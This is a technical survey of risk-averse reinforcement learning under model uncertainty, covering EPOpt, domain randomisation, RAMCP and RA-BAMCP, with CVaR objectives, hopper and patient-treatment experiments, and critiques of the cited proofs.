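In robotics, a physics simulator can supply the separate rollouts needed when transitions are uncertain, thousands at a time. Roboticists often train policies in simulation anyway, because a neural network policy may need tens of thousands of attempts to learn a movement and a real robot can break when it falls. But no simulator matches the robot exactly, and a policy trained on one simulated robot can fail on a real one that is slightly heavier. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) treats the simulator's physical parameters as unknown. It puts a probability distribution over masses, frictions and similar quantities, and trains a single policy on the simulated robots where that policy performs worst.

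### The algorithm

In EPOpt, an environment model m is one setting of the simulator's parameters, and b is the distribution over settings. The stated aim is to optimize the model-tail objective. The policy is a neural network that maps the robot's current state to a distribution over actions. It has no memory and does not receive the parameters, so the same way of moving has to work on all the robots it might control.

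Each iteration of EPOpt (short for Ensemble Policy Optimization) has five steps:

1. Draw N settings from b.
2. Run the current policy for one episode under each setting and record the return.
3. Find the ε-quantile of the N returns.
4. Keep the episodes at or below that quantile and discard the others.
5. Update the policy on the kept episodes with an ordinary policy-gradient method.

With N = 240 and ε = 0.1, each update uses 24 episodes. With ε = 1, the algorithm keeps every episode and maximises the average return over simulators. Rajeswaran and colleagues update the policy using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update.

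The update also needs a baseline. A policy gradient makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. In these experiments the robot earns a bonus for every step it stays upright, so even a bad episode usually has a positive return. Training on the worst tenth could therefore make bad episodes more likely. A baseline estimates the return to expect from each point in the episode, and subtracting it makes the update favour only actions that turned out better than expected. When an algorithm trains on all episodes, the baseline only reduces noise, but the gradient of a tail average is biased without one, as Tamar, Glassner and Mannor showed in 2015. EPOpt fits its baseline to the kept episodes only. In a run without a baseline, performance dropped very quickly once ε fell from 1 to 0.1.

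Starting training with a small ε also made learning unstable. An untrained robot fails in most episodes, so the worst tenth contains only failures and the algorithm discards the rare good episode. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore train at ε = 1 for the first 100 iterations before switching to the target ε. Later researchers named this problem "blindness to success", and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists it among the main limitations of CVaR policy gradients.

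Once it has a policy, the agent can run it on the real robot for an episode and update b. It draws candidate settings m₁, m₂, … from some distribution g and gives each a weight:

weight of mᵢ ∝ ( b(mᵢ) / g(mᵢ) ) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, mᵢ)

The product is the probability of the observed transitions under mᵢ, as in Bayes' rule. The ratio b/g is an importance weight, which corrects for g drawing some settings more often than b would. The agent could draw candidates from b itself, making the ratio 1, but few would come from the region around the true setting if b gave that region very little probability. A uniform g over the whole range is therefore safer. The agent then fits a new distribution to the weighted candidates, retrains the policy on it and repeats. Covering the range takes many more candidates as the number of parameters grows, which Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.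 The agent learns between episodes, but it never chooses an action in order to learn.

### Ranking episodes instead of robots

The stated objective ranks settings by the policy's expected return under each one, while the algorithm ranks single episodes. An episode's return also depends on chance, because the policy samples its actions and the starting state varies. Luck in a single episode can put a robot that the policy usually controls well into the tail, or keep out one it usually controls poorly. EPOpt therefore works on the total-return objective rather than the stated one.

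For example, suppose a tenth of the robots are heavy and always earn 1,500. The others fall in one episode out of ten, earning 500, and earn 3,500 in the rest, so their expected return is 3,200. At ε = 0.1, the model-tail value is 1,500 and the total-return value is 600. Only better control of heavy robots can raise the model-tail value. In a batch of 240 episodes, about 24 come from heavy robots and about 22 are falls by normal ones. EPOpt keeps the 24 episodes with the lowest returns, which are the 22 falls and only two episodes from heavy robots, so the update mostly trains the policy to keep normal robots from falling.

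The two objectives agree at ε = 1, where both are the mean return. They also agree if the setting fully determines the return, or if chance never makes an episode from outside the model tail score lower than one from inside it. Running several episodes per setting and ranking the settings by their average returns would bring the algorithm closer to its stated aim, but would take several times as much simulation.

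The difference may have been small by the end of training in the published experiments. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that, for the policy trained at ε = 0.1, the 10th percentile of returns within a setting was nearly the same as the expected return. The total-return value is also a conservative estimate of the model-tail value, because it is never higher. A policy therefore scores at least as well on the tail of robots as on the tail of episodes.

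### The hopper experiments

The main test robot is the hopper, a simulated one-legged machine with three joints that moves in a vertical plane. Its reward at each step is its forward speed plus 1 for staying up, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the hopper falls. A return above 2,500 roughly means the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling.

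The first experiment varied only the torso mass. Policies trained with TRPO on a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 became unstable at even slightly different masses. A policy trained with EPOpt at ε = 0.1, on masses with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, did well across the whole range.

The main experiment varied four parameters, each with a truncated normal distribution:

| Parameter | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
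|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Ground friction | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Joint damping | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| Armature (joint inertia) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained every policy for 200 iterations with 240 models per iteration, for a total of 48,000 episodes. The first 100 iterations used ε = 1. They then tested the policies on a grid of parameter values. The last column below shows the percentage of results under 2,500, which follows from their percentiles. If the 5th percentile is under 2,500 and the 10th is over it, that percentage is between 5 and 10.

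| ε | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | Share under 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 1928 | 3461 | 25–50% |
| 0.75 | 3133 | 1005 | 1516 | 2187 | 3363 | 25–50% |
| 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 1969 | 3430 | 25–50% |
| 0.4 | 3126 | 1013 | 1241 | 3114 | 3412 | 10–25% |
| 0.3 | 3121 | 1461 | 1635 | 3251 | 3395 | 10–25% |
| 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3259 | 3362 | 10–25% |
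| 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3223 | 3286 | 5–10% |
| 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2841 | 2939 | 5–10% |
| Single most likely model | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1323 | 50–75% |

Most of the improvement in the mean comes from training on many simulators. The mean rises from 1710 for the single most likely model to 3224 at ε = 1, then falls by 5 per cent at ε = 0.1. Training on the tail matters more for the bad cases. The 10th percentile rises from 414 to 1354 at ε = 1 and to 2848 at ε = 0.1, which means that many of the harder versions of the hopper no longer fall.

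At ε = 0.05, the mean and the 10th percentile are both lower than at ε = 0.1. This may be a training problem, since each update uses only 12 episodes. It may also result from the objective, which counts only the worst 5 per cent and so does not reward good performance at the 10th percentile. The policy's 5th percentile fits this second explanation, as it is the highest in the table, though only by 44. The results do not show which explanation is correct.

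More caution, meaning a smaller ε, doesn't always help either. The 10th percentile is lower at ε = 0.5 and 0.4 than at ε = 1, and the 5th percentile is lower at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.4 than at 1. The table gives no spread between training runs, so these reversals may be noise. It also doesn't report CVaR, which the algorithm is supposed to maximise. The test grid gives more weight to extreme robots than b does, so the table's 10th percentile is not the cutoff for the worst tenth that the policy trained on at ε = 0.1.

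Another experiment tested the policy on torso masses missing from the training distribution. Friction, damping and armature varied as before, but every training robot had a torso mass of 6. The policy trained at ε = 0.1 still performed well over a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass had varied in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues compare this policy with one trained on a single model but not with one trained at ε = 1, so the robustness may come from randomising the other parameters rather than from training on the worst tenth.

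EPOpt's adaptation run started with the true mass and friction far from where b had most of its probability. After five episodes on the target robot, the return was above 2,500, and after 11 the policy was good. TRPO without a model would need more than 20,000 episodes on the target to do as well. That comparison leaves out the simulated episodes that EPOpt uses to retrain its policy. The target robot was also simulated, a hopper with parameters that b could represent, so the run shows that the update can find the right simulator when there is one.

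### An independent test

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested EPOpt on six control tasks, adding it to two standard learning algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor of TRPO, and advantage actor-critic (A2C). They measured how often the agent completed the task in three situations: training and testing on one fixed simulator, training and testing on the same randomised range, and testing on simulators unlike those in training. With ordinary feed-forward networks, the average success rates in per cent were:

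| Method | One fixed simulator | Same randomised range | Unlike training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |

EPOpt with PPO did better on average than plain PPO. It improved results on three tasks with continuous actions (Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper) but did worse on three with discrete actions (CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot). With A2C, EPOpt mostly failed to learn anything. Plain A2C had the highest success rate on simulators unlike those in training. That score combines results from agents trained on one fixed simulator and agents trained on randomised ones.

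Packer and colleagues conclude that continuous actions are important for EPOpt. The rewards may matter too. In MountainCar and Acrobot, the agent gets −1 per step until it succeeds or runs out of time, so all failed episodes have the same return. Once the tail contains only failures, their returns give the algorithm no information about which came closest to success.

With only one fixed simulator, the model-tail objective is the expected return at every ε, so if EPOpt optimized that objective, it should learn what the plain algorithm learns. But when Packer and colleagues trained on one such simulator, adding EPOpt to A2C lowered the success rate from 78.1 to 2.5 per cent. Selecting unlucky episodes may not be the only cause, because the experiment used 100 complete episodes per iteration and 15,000 in total, which allows only 150 iterations, 100 of them at ε = 1.

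### Simulator randomisation since then

Training on randomly varied simulators, usually called domain randomisation, is now the standard way of moving a policy from simulation to a real robot. Most of this work maximises average return across simulators, which is what EPOpt does at ε = 1. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls domain randomisation the de facto tool for the job and defines it as an average over simulators. Recent applications also use the average. For example, *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises expected return over a family of simulated powertrains. Developers draw new parameters for each training episode, and *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) credits much of the method's success to running many simulators in parallel.

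Averaging can also produce cautious behaviour. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balances an inverted pendulum. One policy trained with fixed parameters, and another with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10 per cent either way. The randomised policy earned less reward during training (398 against 428), but more over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters (643 against 440).

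Wider parameter ranges make the policy more robust but less precise. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that a policy trained on very different robots may move conservatively even on the normal one. For tasks that need speed or accuracy, Lee recommends measuring the important parameters first, then randomising only what remains uncertain, using plausible combinations of values. EPOpt's Bayesian update does something similar automatically. Lee's advice covers which simulators to include and how widely to vary them, but does not involve selecting a tail.

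In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) study a method that fits a Gaussian distribution over simulator parameters to recorded transitions from the real system, then trains a policy for average performance over that distribution. They prove that the fitted distribution concentrates at the true parameters as the data grow. The proof assumes that the true system is one of the simulators, that every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution, and that the data contain enough information to identify the parameters. They show that a weaker condition can replace the minimum probability. If the data cover too little, the fit approaches a set of distributions that fit the data equally well. If no simulator is right, it approaches the best available fit.

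In the limit, the choice of ε stops mattering, because the tail of a single model is that model. With little data, however, the fitted distribution is a poor basis for caution. The method maximises

Πₜ E[ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, m) ], with m drawn from the fitted distribution

which averages over models separately for each transition, as if every transition could come from a different robot. A posterior instead multiplies the probabilities of all the transitions under each model, as EPOpt's update does. After a single transition, the best fit is just the model that makes that transition most likely, with no spread at all, even though the agent knows almost nothing. A tail over that distribution would provide no protection.

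An example by As and colleagues shows that randomised training can fail to keep an agent's expected cost, such as collisions, within a budget when all the simulators are wrong. The agent chooses once between two actions and then stays for ever in one of two states. One state brings a reward and a cost at every step, and the other brings neither. For instance, action 1 leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 in every simulator and action 2 with probability 0.5, while the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The budget allows a probability of at most 0.6. An agent trained in simulation picks action 1, which earns more and appears to just meet the budget, but exceeds the budget in reality.

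Taking the tail over episodes could help, but taking it over models wouldn't, because all the simulators are the same. At ε = 5/6, the adversary for the episode tail can raise the probability of the costly state by a factor of 1.2, to 0.72 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2, so the agent has to choose action 2. This works only at exactly ε = 5/6. If ε is smaller, neither action fits the budget, and if it is larger, the agent can still choose action 1 some of the time, which is unsafe.

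As and colleagues found the same failure on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on the real machines. Their method, SPiDR, also trains on the average, but adds a penalty to the cost of actions whose outcomes differ between simulators. It met the constraint on both robots and completed all its trials on the Go1. With RAMU, which uses coherent risk measures (the family that includes CVaR), the Go1 followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the others, though they ran RAMU with its default settings. SPiDR's safety theorem requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the true gap between simulation and reality. Simulated data alone cannot reveal that gap, so in practice the developer has to set the penalty by experiment.

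Researchers still train on tails. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) combines mild randomisation of joint properties and sensor noise with a CVaR constraint. The policy maximises its mean return while keeping the CVaR of the return above a threshold that rises during training. All episodes therefore contribute to learning, which avoids much of EPOpt's early difficulty. Like EPOpt's algorithm, the method uses a tail of episodes rather than a tail of models.

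They tested two of these policies and plain PPO on a real Unitree Go2 robot:

| Policy | Success on ramp | Success on simulated rough grass | Reward per second on flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 1.05 |
| ε = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.31 |
| Plain PPO | 30% | 55% | 1.35 |

Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per setting, which cannot give exactly these percentages and are too few for the smaller differences to mean much. Still, both tail-trained policies did clearly better than PPO on the ramp. The most cautious one sometimes failed there because its steps were too short to climb. In simulation, too, the best ε depended on the disturbance. The smallest values did best with delayed commands, rough ground and pushes; 0.25 did best with changed friction; and plain PPO did best on a slope.

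Zeng and Dixit therefore have the robot try the three policies in short episodes and increasingly use the one with the highest observed reward. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the best policy within about two minutes. This method selects for average reward, not safety, and the robot has to be able to survive trying the policies that turn out to be wrong.

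## RAMCP: planning against an adversary who changes the prior

EPOpt's policy has no memory, so it cannot learn about the robot during an episode. Sharma and colleagues designed Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RAMCP) to allow this learning. It searches a tree of possible histories to find a policy that depends on the whole history and maximises the model-tail objective. Unlike the k-of-N algorithm, which draws new models in every round, RAMCP uses a fixed list of M models and the exact CVaR adversary.

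### One move for the adversary

Write V(π, m) for the expected return of policy π under model m. In its reweighting form, the model-tail objective is

max over π of min over b′ of Σₘ b′(m) · V(π, m), subject to 0 ≤ b′(m) ≤ b(m)/ε and Σₘ b′(m) = 1

Sharma and colleagues treat this as a game. The adversary moves once, before the episode, by replacing the prior b with a tilted prior b′. Chance then draws a model from b′, and the agent plays the episode without knowing which model it is in.

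Once b′ is fixed, the sum is the expected return in an ordinary Bayes-adaptive MDP with prior b′, so standard planning methods can maximise it, including backward induction, which fails on the model-tail objective itself. This helps only if the agent may plan after the adversary has chosen b′, but in the objective the adversary chooses last.

As Bäuerle and Rieder proved, the order does not matter, and in a finite problem the reason is simple. With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies d. A policy that randomises its actions is equivalent to drawing one deterministic policy at the start, with probabilities σ(d), and following it. The agent's expected return is therefore

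Σ_d Σₘ σ(d) · b′(m) · V(d, m)

which is linear in σ when b′ is fixed and linear in b′ when σ is fixed. Both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies and the max and min can trade places. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for an adversary who may choose any prior, which is the limit as ε goes to 0. A cap of b(m)/ε leaves the adversary a smaller convex set, so the argument holds for every ε.

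The agent can therefore look for the tilted prior b* under which a Bayes-optimal agent does worst. The solutions to the original problem are all best replies to b*, but b* can have other best replies too. Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that several deterministic policies often tie at b*, and that only a particular mixture of them is safe against other priors.

### An example with two pulls

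Sharma and colleagues' smallest test problem has two models, with prior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The agent chooses among four actions, twice:

| Action | Reward under model 1 | Reward under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 (probability 0.8) or −1 (0.2) | 1 (0.2) or −1 (0.8) |
| 4 | 1 (0.2) or −1 (0.8) | 1 (0.8) or −1 (0.2) |

Taking action 1 or 2 reveals the model. The agent can then take action 3 under model 1 or action 4 under model 2, each of which returns 0.6 on average. The expected return from starting with action 1 is therefore 0.5 under model 1 and 0.6 under model 2. Starting with action 2 gives 1.1 under model 1 and 0.1 under model 2.

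If model 1 has probability q, these plans are worth 0.6 − 0.1q and 0.1 + q. At the prior, q is 0.6 and action 2 wins by 0.70 to 0.54. The plans tie at q = 5/11, or about 0.45, and action 1 is better below that. (For any q between 0.33 and 0.92, the better of these two plans also beats starting with action 3 or 4.)

The adversary can raise the probability of model 2 from 0.4 to at most 0.4/ε. At ε = 0.75 that is 0.53, which leaves q at 0.47, so action 2 is still the best start. At ε = 0.5 the limit is 0.8, and the adversary can push q well below 5/11. The change comes at ε = 11/15, or about 0.73. Below that, the worst prior for a Bayes-optimal agent is exactly q = 5/11, and the solution is to start with action 1 with probability 10/11 and action 2 with probability 1/11:

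| First action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean under the prior | CVaR at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Mixture | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.555 |

An agent restricted to deterministic policies would start with action 1 and lose about a tenth of the attainable CVaR. The loss can be much larger. *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) gives an example in which a manager chooses one of five projects whose success probabilities are uncertain. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of $0.22 million, while a random choice among the other four has $0.55 million. *The Value of Randomized Solutions in Mixed-Integer Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Delage and Saif, 2018) reports that in realistic one-off planning problems, randomising cut the worst-case expected cost by up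 to 31 per cent for some assignment problems and by less for choosing where to build facilities.

The agent gets this benefit only if it commits to the result of the draw. If the draw selects action 2 in the example, the agent has a plan whose CVaR is 0.30 and would prefer to switch to action 1. An agent that always switched would be following the deterministic policy again.

### RAMCP-F: one tree for every prior

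RAMCP solves the game by fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly makes the best reply to the average of the other's past choices. The averaging is essential. In the two-pull problem at ε = 0.25, the adversary's latest choice kept jumping between extremes, but its running average settled.

Done directly, this would mean solving a new Bayes-adaptive problem in every round, to ever greater accuracy. RAMCP-F avoids that by keeping a single tree of histories and adding to it. Each round has four steps:

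1. Simulate every model m from the starting state, trying every action at every step and sampling one next state for each. Add a weight of M · b′(m) to each history visited.
2. Record the return of the current best policy in each model, and average it with the returns from earlier rounds. This estimates how well the agent's average policy does under m.
3. Work backwards through the whole tree to find the best action at each history. The probability of a next state is the share of the accumulated weight that went to it.
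4. Choose the next b′ by raising the probability of the worst models to their caps until no probability is left.

Sharma and colleagues write the last step as a linear program, which also covers other risk measures. For CVaR, sorting the models is enough.

Simulations from earlier rounds stay useful because the weights add up across rounds. The total weight on a history, divided by M and the number of rounds, approaches the probability of that history under the average of all the tilted priors so far. Fictitious play requires a best reply to that average. The algorithm doesn't need to compute a posterior, because models that produce a history more often add their weight to it more often. It simulates all models equally often because the adversary's choice requires an estimate of the agent's performance under every model, including those that currently have zero probability.

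Sharma and colleagues prove that the policy converges in probability to an optimal one. They argue that the estimates become exact, so both players' replies approach best replies, and that fictitious play with such replies converges in any two-player zero-sum game. One bound in the proof has k² where it should have k, the number of rounds. This makes the estimates appear to converge too fast, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the error.

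More seriously, the proof is about a different policy from the one the algorithm returns. It covers the mixture that draws one past best reply and follows it throughout. The algorithm counts how often each action was best at each history, even in rounds whose best policy would never have reached that history. Suppose half the best replies turn left and then go up, and the other half turn right but would have gone down after turning left. The mixture always goes up after a left turn, but the counts give up and down equal probability. This doesn't affect the two-pull problem, where only the first action is random. In larger problems, the algorithm should weight every round equally and count its actions only at histories its policy could reach.

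The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and fictitious play can be very slow. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) prove in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that for every integer k ≥ 2 there is a zero-sum game in which the players' distance from equilibrium shrinks only as t^(−1/k) after t rounds. With 20 actions per player, k can be 4, and halving the distance then takes 16 times as many rounds. They designed these games to be slow, and RAMCP's games may converge faster, but the known general guarantee is even weaker. It is t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for a game in which one player has m choices and the other has n. The two-pull problem has 64 deterministic policies and two extreme tilted priors, so the exponent is −1/64, though in practice fictitious play settled within about 2,000 rounds.

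Kleine Buening and colleagues solve a similar game with a cutting-plane method. Each round finds the Bayes-optimal policy for one prior and uses it to rule out, with high probability, at least a third of the priors that might still be the worst case. This takes far fewer rounds when there are few models, but each round requires solving a complete Bayes-adaptive problem, which RAMCP avoids by using a single tree.

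### RAMCP-I: updating as it goes

The backward pass in RAMCP-F visits the whole tree in every round. RAMCP-I skips it and instead updates a running average of the return at each history during simulation, as most tree-search algorithms do. Some returns in that average come from early rounds, when the agent was choosing worse actions later in the episode and the adversary had a different prior. Sharma and colleagues therefore give no convergence proof for this version.

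The RAMCP paper claims that the algorithm's weighted averages converge to the correct values when the tilted prior is fixed. This is true only at the start of the tree, because the algorithm divides by the number of visits to a history instead of by their total weight. In the two-pull problem, suppose the tilted prior gives model 2 a probability of 0.8. Each simulation of model 2 then has a weight of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so once the agent has identified that model, the algorithm records the value of action 4 as 0.96 instead of 0.6. The error is harmless because it multiplies the values of all actions at a history by the same factor, which leaves the best action unchanged.

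### The experiments

On the two-pull problem, Sharma and colleagues ran both versions at several tail fractions ε between 0.25 and 1, and both versions reached similar values. Given the payoffs, one policy is optimal at ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.62, and another at 0.75 and 1, so the experiment cannot show caution increasing gradually.

They then tested the policies while shifting the true distribution over models away from the prior, until model 2 was almost certain. The cautious policies returned somewhat less when the prior was right but lost less when it was wrong. For exact solutions, the risk-neutral policy's return falls from 0.70 to 0.10 over that range, while the cautious mixture's stays at 0.555. Another baseline did consistently worse. It used the same risk measure but chose actions from the current state alone, so it could not use information from the first pull.

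The larger test involves treating a simplified patient. Health runs from 0 (death) to 19 and starts at 3, and each of three treatments can change it by up to 3 points either way, so the first dose can kill. The reward at each step is the new health level divided by 20, with a penalty of 2 for death. There are 15 randomly generated response profiles. One has a prior probability of 0.25 and the rest have 0.0536 each. At ε = 0.6 the adversary can raise these to at most 0.42 and 0.09, and at ε = 0.2 it can make the first profile certain. Under each profile, a treatment usually has one dominant effect, so a single dose is very informative about which profile the patient has.

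Sharma and colleagues ran RAMCP-I for 12,500 rounds with a horizon of four steps, 500 times for each tail fraction, and plotted the results. With an accurate prior, the policy for ε = 1 had the highest return, but its return fell quickly as the true distribution moved away from the prior. The policy for ε = 0.2 was the least sensitive to this change but had a lower return when the prior was accurate. They recommend ε = 0.6 as a compromise because it added robustness with little loss of return. The plot ends at a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of about 1.6, roughly the furthest that the adversary can move any prior at ε = 0.2. It therefore does not show how the policies perform with larger errors in the prior.

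The other baseline replaced each reward r with exp(−γr), a common way of adding risk aversion, with γ set to 0.1, 0.8 or 1.5. Sharma and colleagues report that it did worse than RAMCP under every distribution they tried. This is surprising for γ = 0.1, where the exponential is nearly linear over the range of rewards and the baseline should behave much like the risk-neutral policy. The poor performance may arise because exp(−γr) is a positive cost at every step. If the episode ends at death, a planner that minimises total cost can lower it by letting the patient die early. The result is therefore weak evidence against exponential risk measures in general.

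### Limits

RAMCP needs a finite list of models because it simulates each one in every round and gives each its own weight. An agent with a continuous posterior has to sample models from it first, and reweighting the sample cannot protect the agent from a model that the sample left out. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) makes the related criticism that RAMCP assumes a specific parametric form for the uncertainty about transitions and is of limited use when the real dynamics differ from that form.

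RAMCP requires so much computation that it is limited to short horizons. Trying every action at each of four steps takes up to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 simulated transitions per patient model, or 22.5 million over the whole run. Eight steps would take 82 times as many. Ordinary tree search saves work by concentrating on promising actions, but Sharma and colleagues could not prove that it converges while the adversary keeps changing the prior.

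Later work on large finite sets of models reduces the policy's memory instead. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) trains a controller with a fixed number of internal states for problems in which the agent sees neither the model nor the full state. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem. Both methods plan for the single worst model, so they don't involve reweighting a prior or choosing a tail fraction.

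RAMCP's guarantee also requires the agent to follow the original policy to the end. If the agent reran RAMCP after each observation, using the posterior as the new prior, the adversary could increase a model's probability by a factor of up to 1/ε each time. The agent would then be closer to optimizing the nested objective.

RAMCP averages over random outcomes within each model, however small ε is. In the two-pull problem, an agent that starts with action 1 and then follows RAMCP's plan has a 20 per cent chance of a total return of −1 or lower, because actions 3 and 4 sometimes fail even when the agent knows the model. It could avoid any loss by taking action 2 next under model 1, for a total of 0.4, or repeating action 1 under model 2, for a total of 0. For the agent to value that safety, the adversary must also be able to change the transition probabilities during play, as it can in Rigter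 and colleagues' algorithm RA-BAMCP.

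## RA-BAMCP: caution about the model and about chance together

In RAMCP, the adversary moves once, before the episode, and can change only the prior. Rigter and colleagues let the adversary move after every action, so it can also make unlucky transitions more likely. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RA-BAMCP), is designed to optimize the total-return objective, which treats a bad episode the same whether a bad model or bad luck caused it. In experiments, it had lower average return but better results in the tail, as intended. However, the theorem that connects its search to CVaR is false, and the method can choose the wrong policy no matter how much computation it uses.

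### One budget for models and luck

A Bayes-adaptive MDP has known transition probabilities, so the return of a policy has a single distribution. Its CVaR is the mean under an adversary who may multiply the probability of any history by at most 1/ε. Proposition 1 of the paper splits that factor into parts. Let δ(m) be the factor by which the adversary changes the prior probability of model m, and let ξₘ(s, a, s′) be the factor by which it changes a transition probability within that model. Then CVaR_ε(R) is the lowest expected return the adversary can bring about, subject to

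δ(m) · ξₘ(s₀, a₀, s₁) · ξₘ(s₁, a₁, s₂) · … ≤ 1/ε, for every model m and every history

with all the changed probabilities still summing to 1. Because the factors multiply, an adversary that doubles the probability of a model has only half its budget left for the transitions in it.

In the two-pull problem from the previous section, suppose the agent starts with action 1 and then takes the gamble that suits the model, which has a 20 per cent chance of paying −1 instead of 1. The worst total is −1.1, which occurs when model 1 is true and the gamble fails, with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. At ε = 0.12, the adversary's budget is 1/0.12 = 8.33. It multiplies the probability of model 1 by 1.67 and the probability of failure by 5, which makes both certain and uses the whole budget. At ε = 0.2, the budget is 5. The adversary then keeps the models' probabilities unchanged and makes failure certain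 under both, which gives a CVaR of −1.06.

The previous section also described a safer plan, with a total of 0.4 under model 1 and 0 under model 2. Its return is fixed once the model is known, so the worst the adversary can do is make model 2 certain, which gives a CVaR of 0 at ε = 0.2. The total-return objective therefore ranks the safer plan above the gambles. The model-tail objective reverses this ranking and gives the gambles a value of 0.5, because their average return is good under both models.

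The proposition as printed needs a correction, because it allows only one factor per transition regardless of the history, which can leave the adversary too weak. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 1/2 on each of two days, stays broken once it breaks, and gives a reward of −1 for each day it is broken. There is only one model, and the return is −2, −1 or 0 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. At ε = 0.75, the CVaR is (0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−1)) / 0.75 = −1.67. To reach this value, the adversary must raise the probability of a breakdown to 2/3 on the first day and to 1 on the second. If it must use the same factor on both days, it can raise the probability to at most 2/3 on each, which gives a mean return of −1.56. The equality holds in general once the factors may depend on the history.

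### The remaining budget as part of the state

A continuous prior covers infinitely many models, so the adversary cannot choose a factor for each. Rigter and colleagues therefore let it change the averaged transition probabilities of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which already combine uncertainty about the model with uncertainty about chance. When the adversary makes a traffic jam more likely, it raises the probability of both bad luck and the models with heavy traffic.

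The state of the resulting game is (s, h, y), where y starts at ε and the adversary's remaining budget is 1/y. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action a and receives its reward.
2. The adversary picks a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y for each possible next state, so that the changed probabilities sum to 1.
3. Chance draws s′ from the changed probabilities, and y becomes y · ξ(s′).

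The variable y acts as the tail fraction for the rest of the episode. In the two-pull example at ε = 0.12, y rises to 0.2 when the agent learns that model 1 is true and to 1 when the gamble fails. Once y is 1, the adversary can no longer change any probabilities, and the agent maximises its average return. Along histories that the adversary has made less likely, y falls, so the agent becomes more cautious after good luck. Unlike in repeated runs of RAMCP, the adversary's budget carries over from step to step, so the total change to any history's probability stays within a factor of 1/ε.

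Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed this construction in 2015 for a single known MDP. Rigter and colleagues extend it in their Proposition 2, where they state that the best achievable CVaR equals the value of the game in which the agent chooses its action based on (s, h, y) to maximise the expected return, while the adversary tries to minimise it.

### Searching the game

RA-BAMCP estimates the value of this game by Monte Carlo tree search. The tree alternates between nodes for the agent's moves, the adversary's moves and random outcomes. In each simulation, the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. The adversary picks the move with the lowest estimated value minus a similar bonus. When a simulation leaves the tree, a simple default policy finishes the episode, and the algorithm averages the result into every node on the path.

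The adversary has a continuum of moves, one for each permitted set of factors. RA-BAMCP starts with a few moves at each node and adds more as visits accumulate, reaching roughly N^0.2 after N visits. A node with 100,000 visits has about ten moves, and if these were chosen at random, they would probably all be poor. RA-BAMCP instead chooses them by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and an uncertainty at every point, to the moves tried so far and their estimated values. It then adds the move that minimises the predicted value minus twice its standard deviation, so the adversary explores moves that look damaging or whose values are uncertain.

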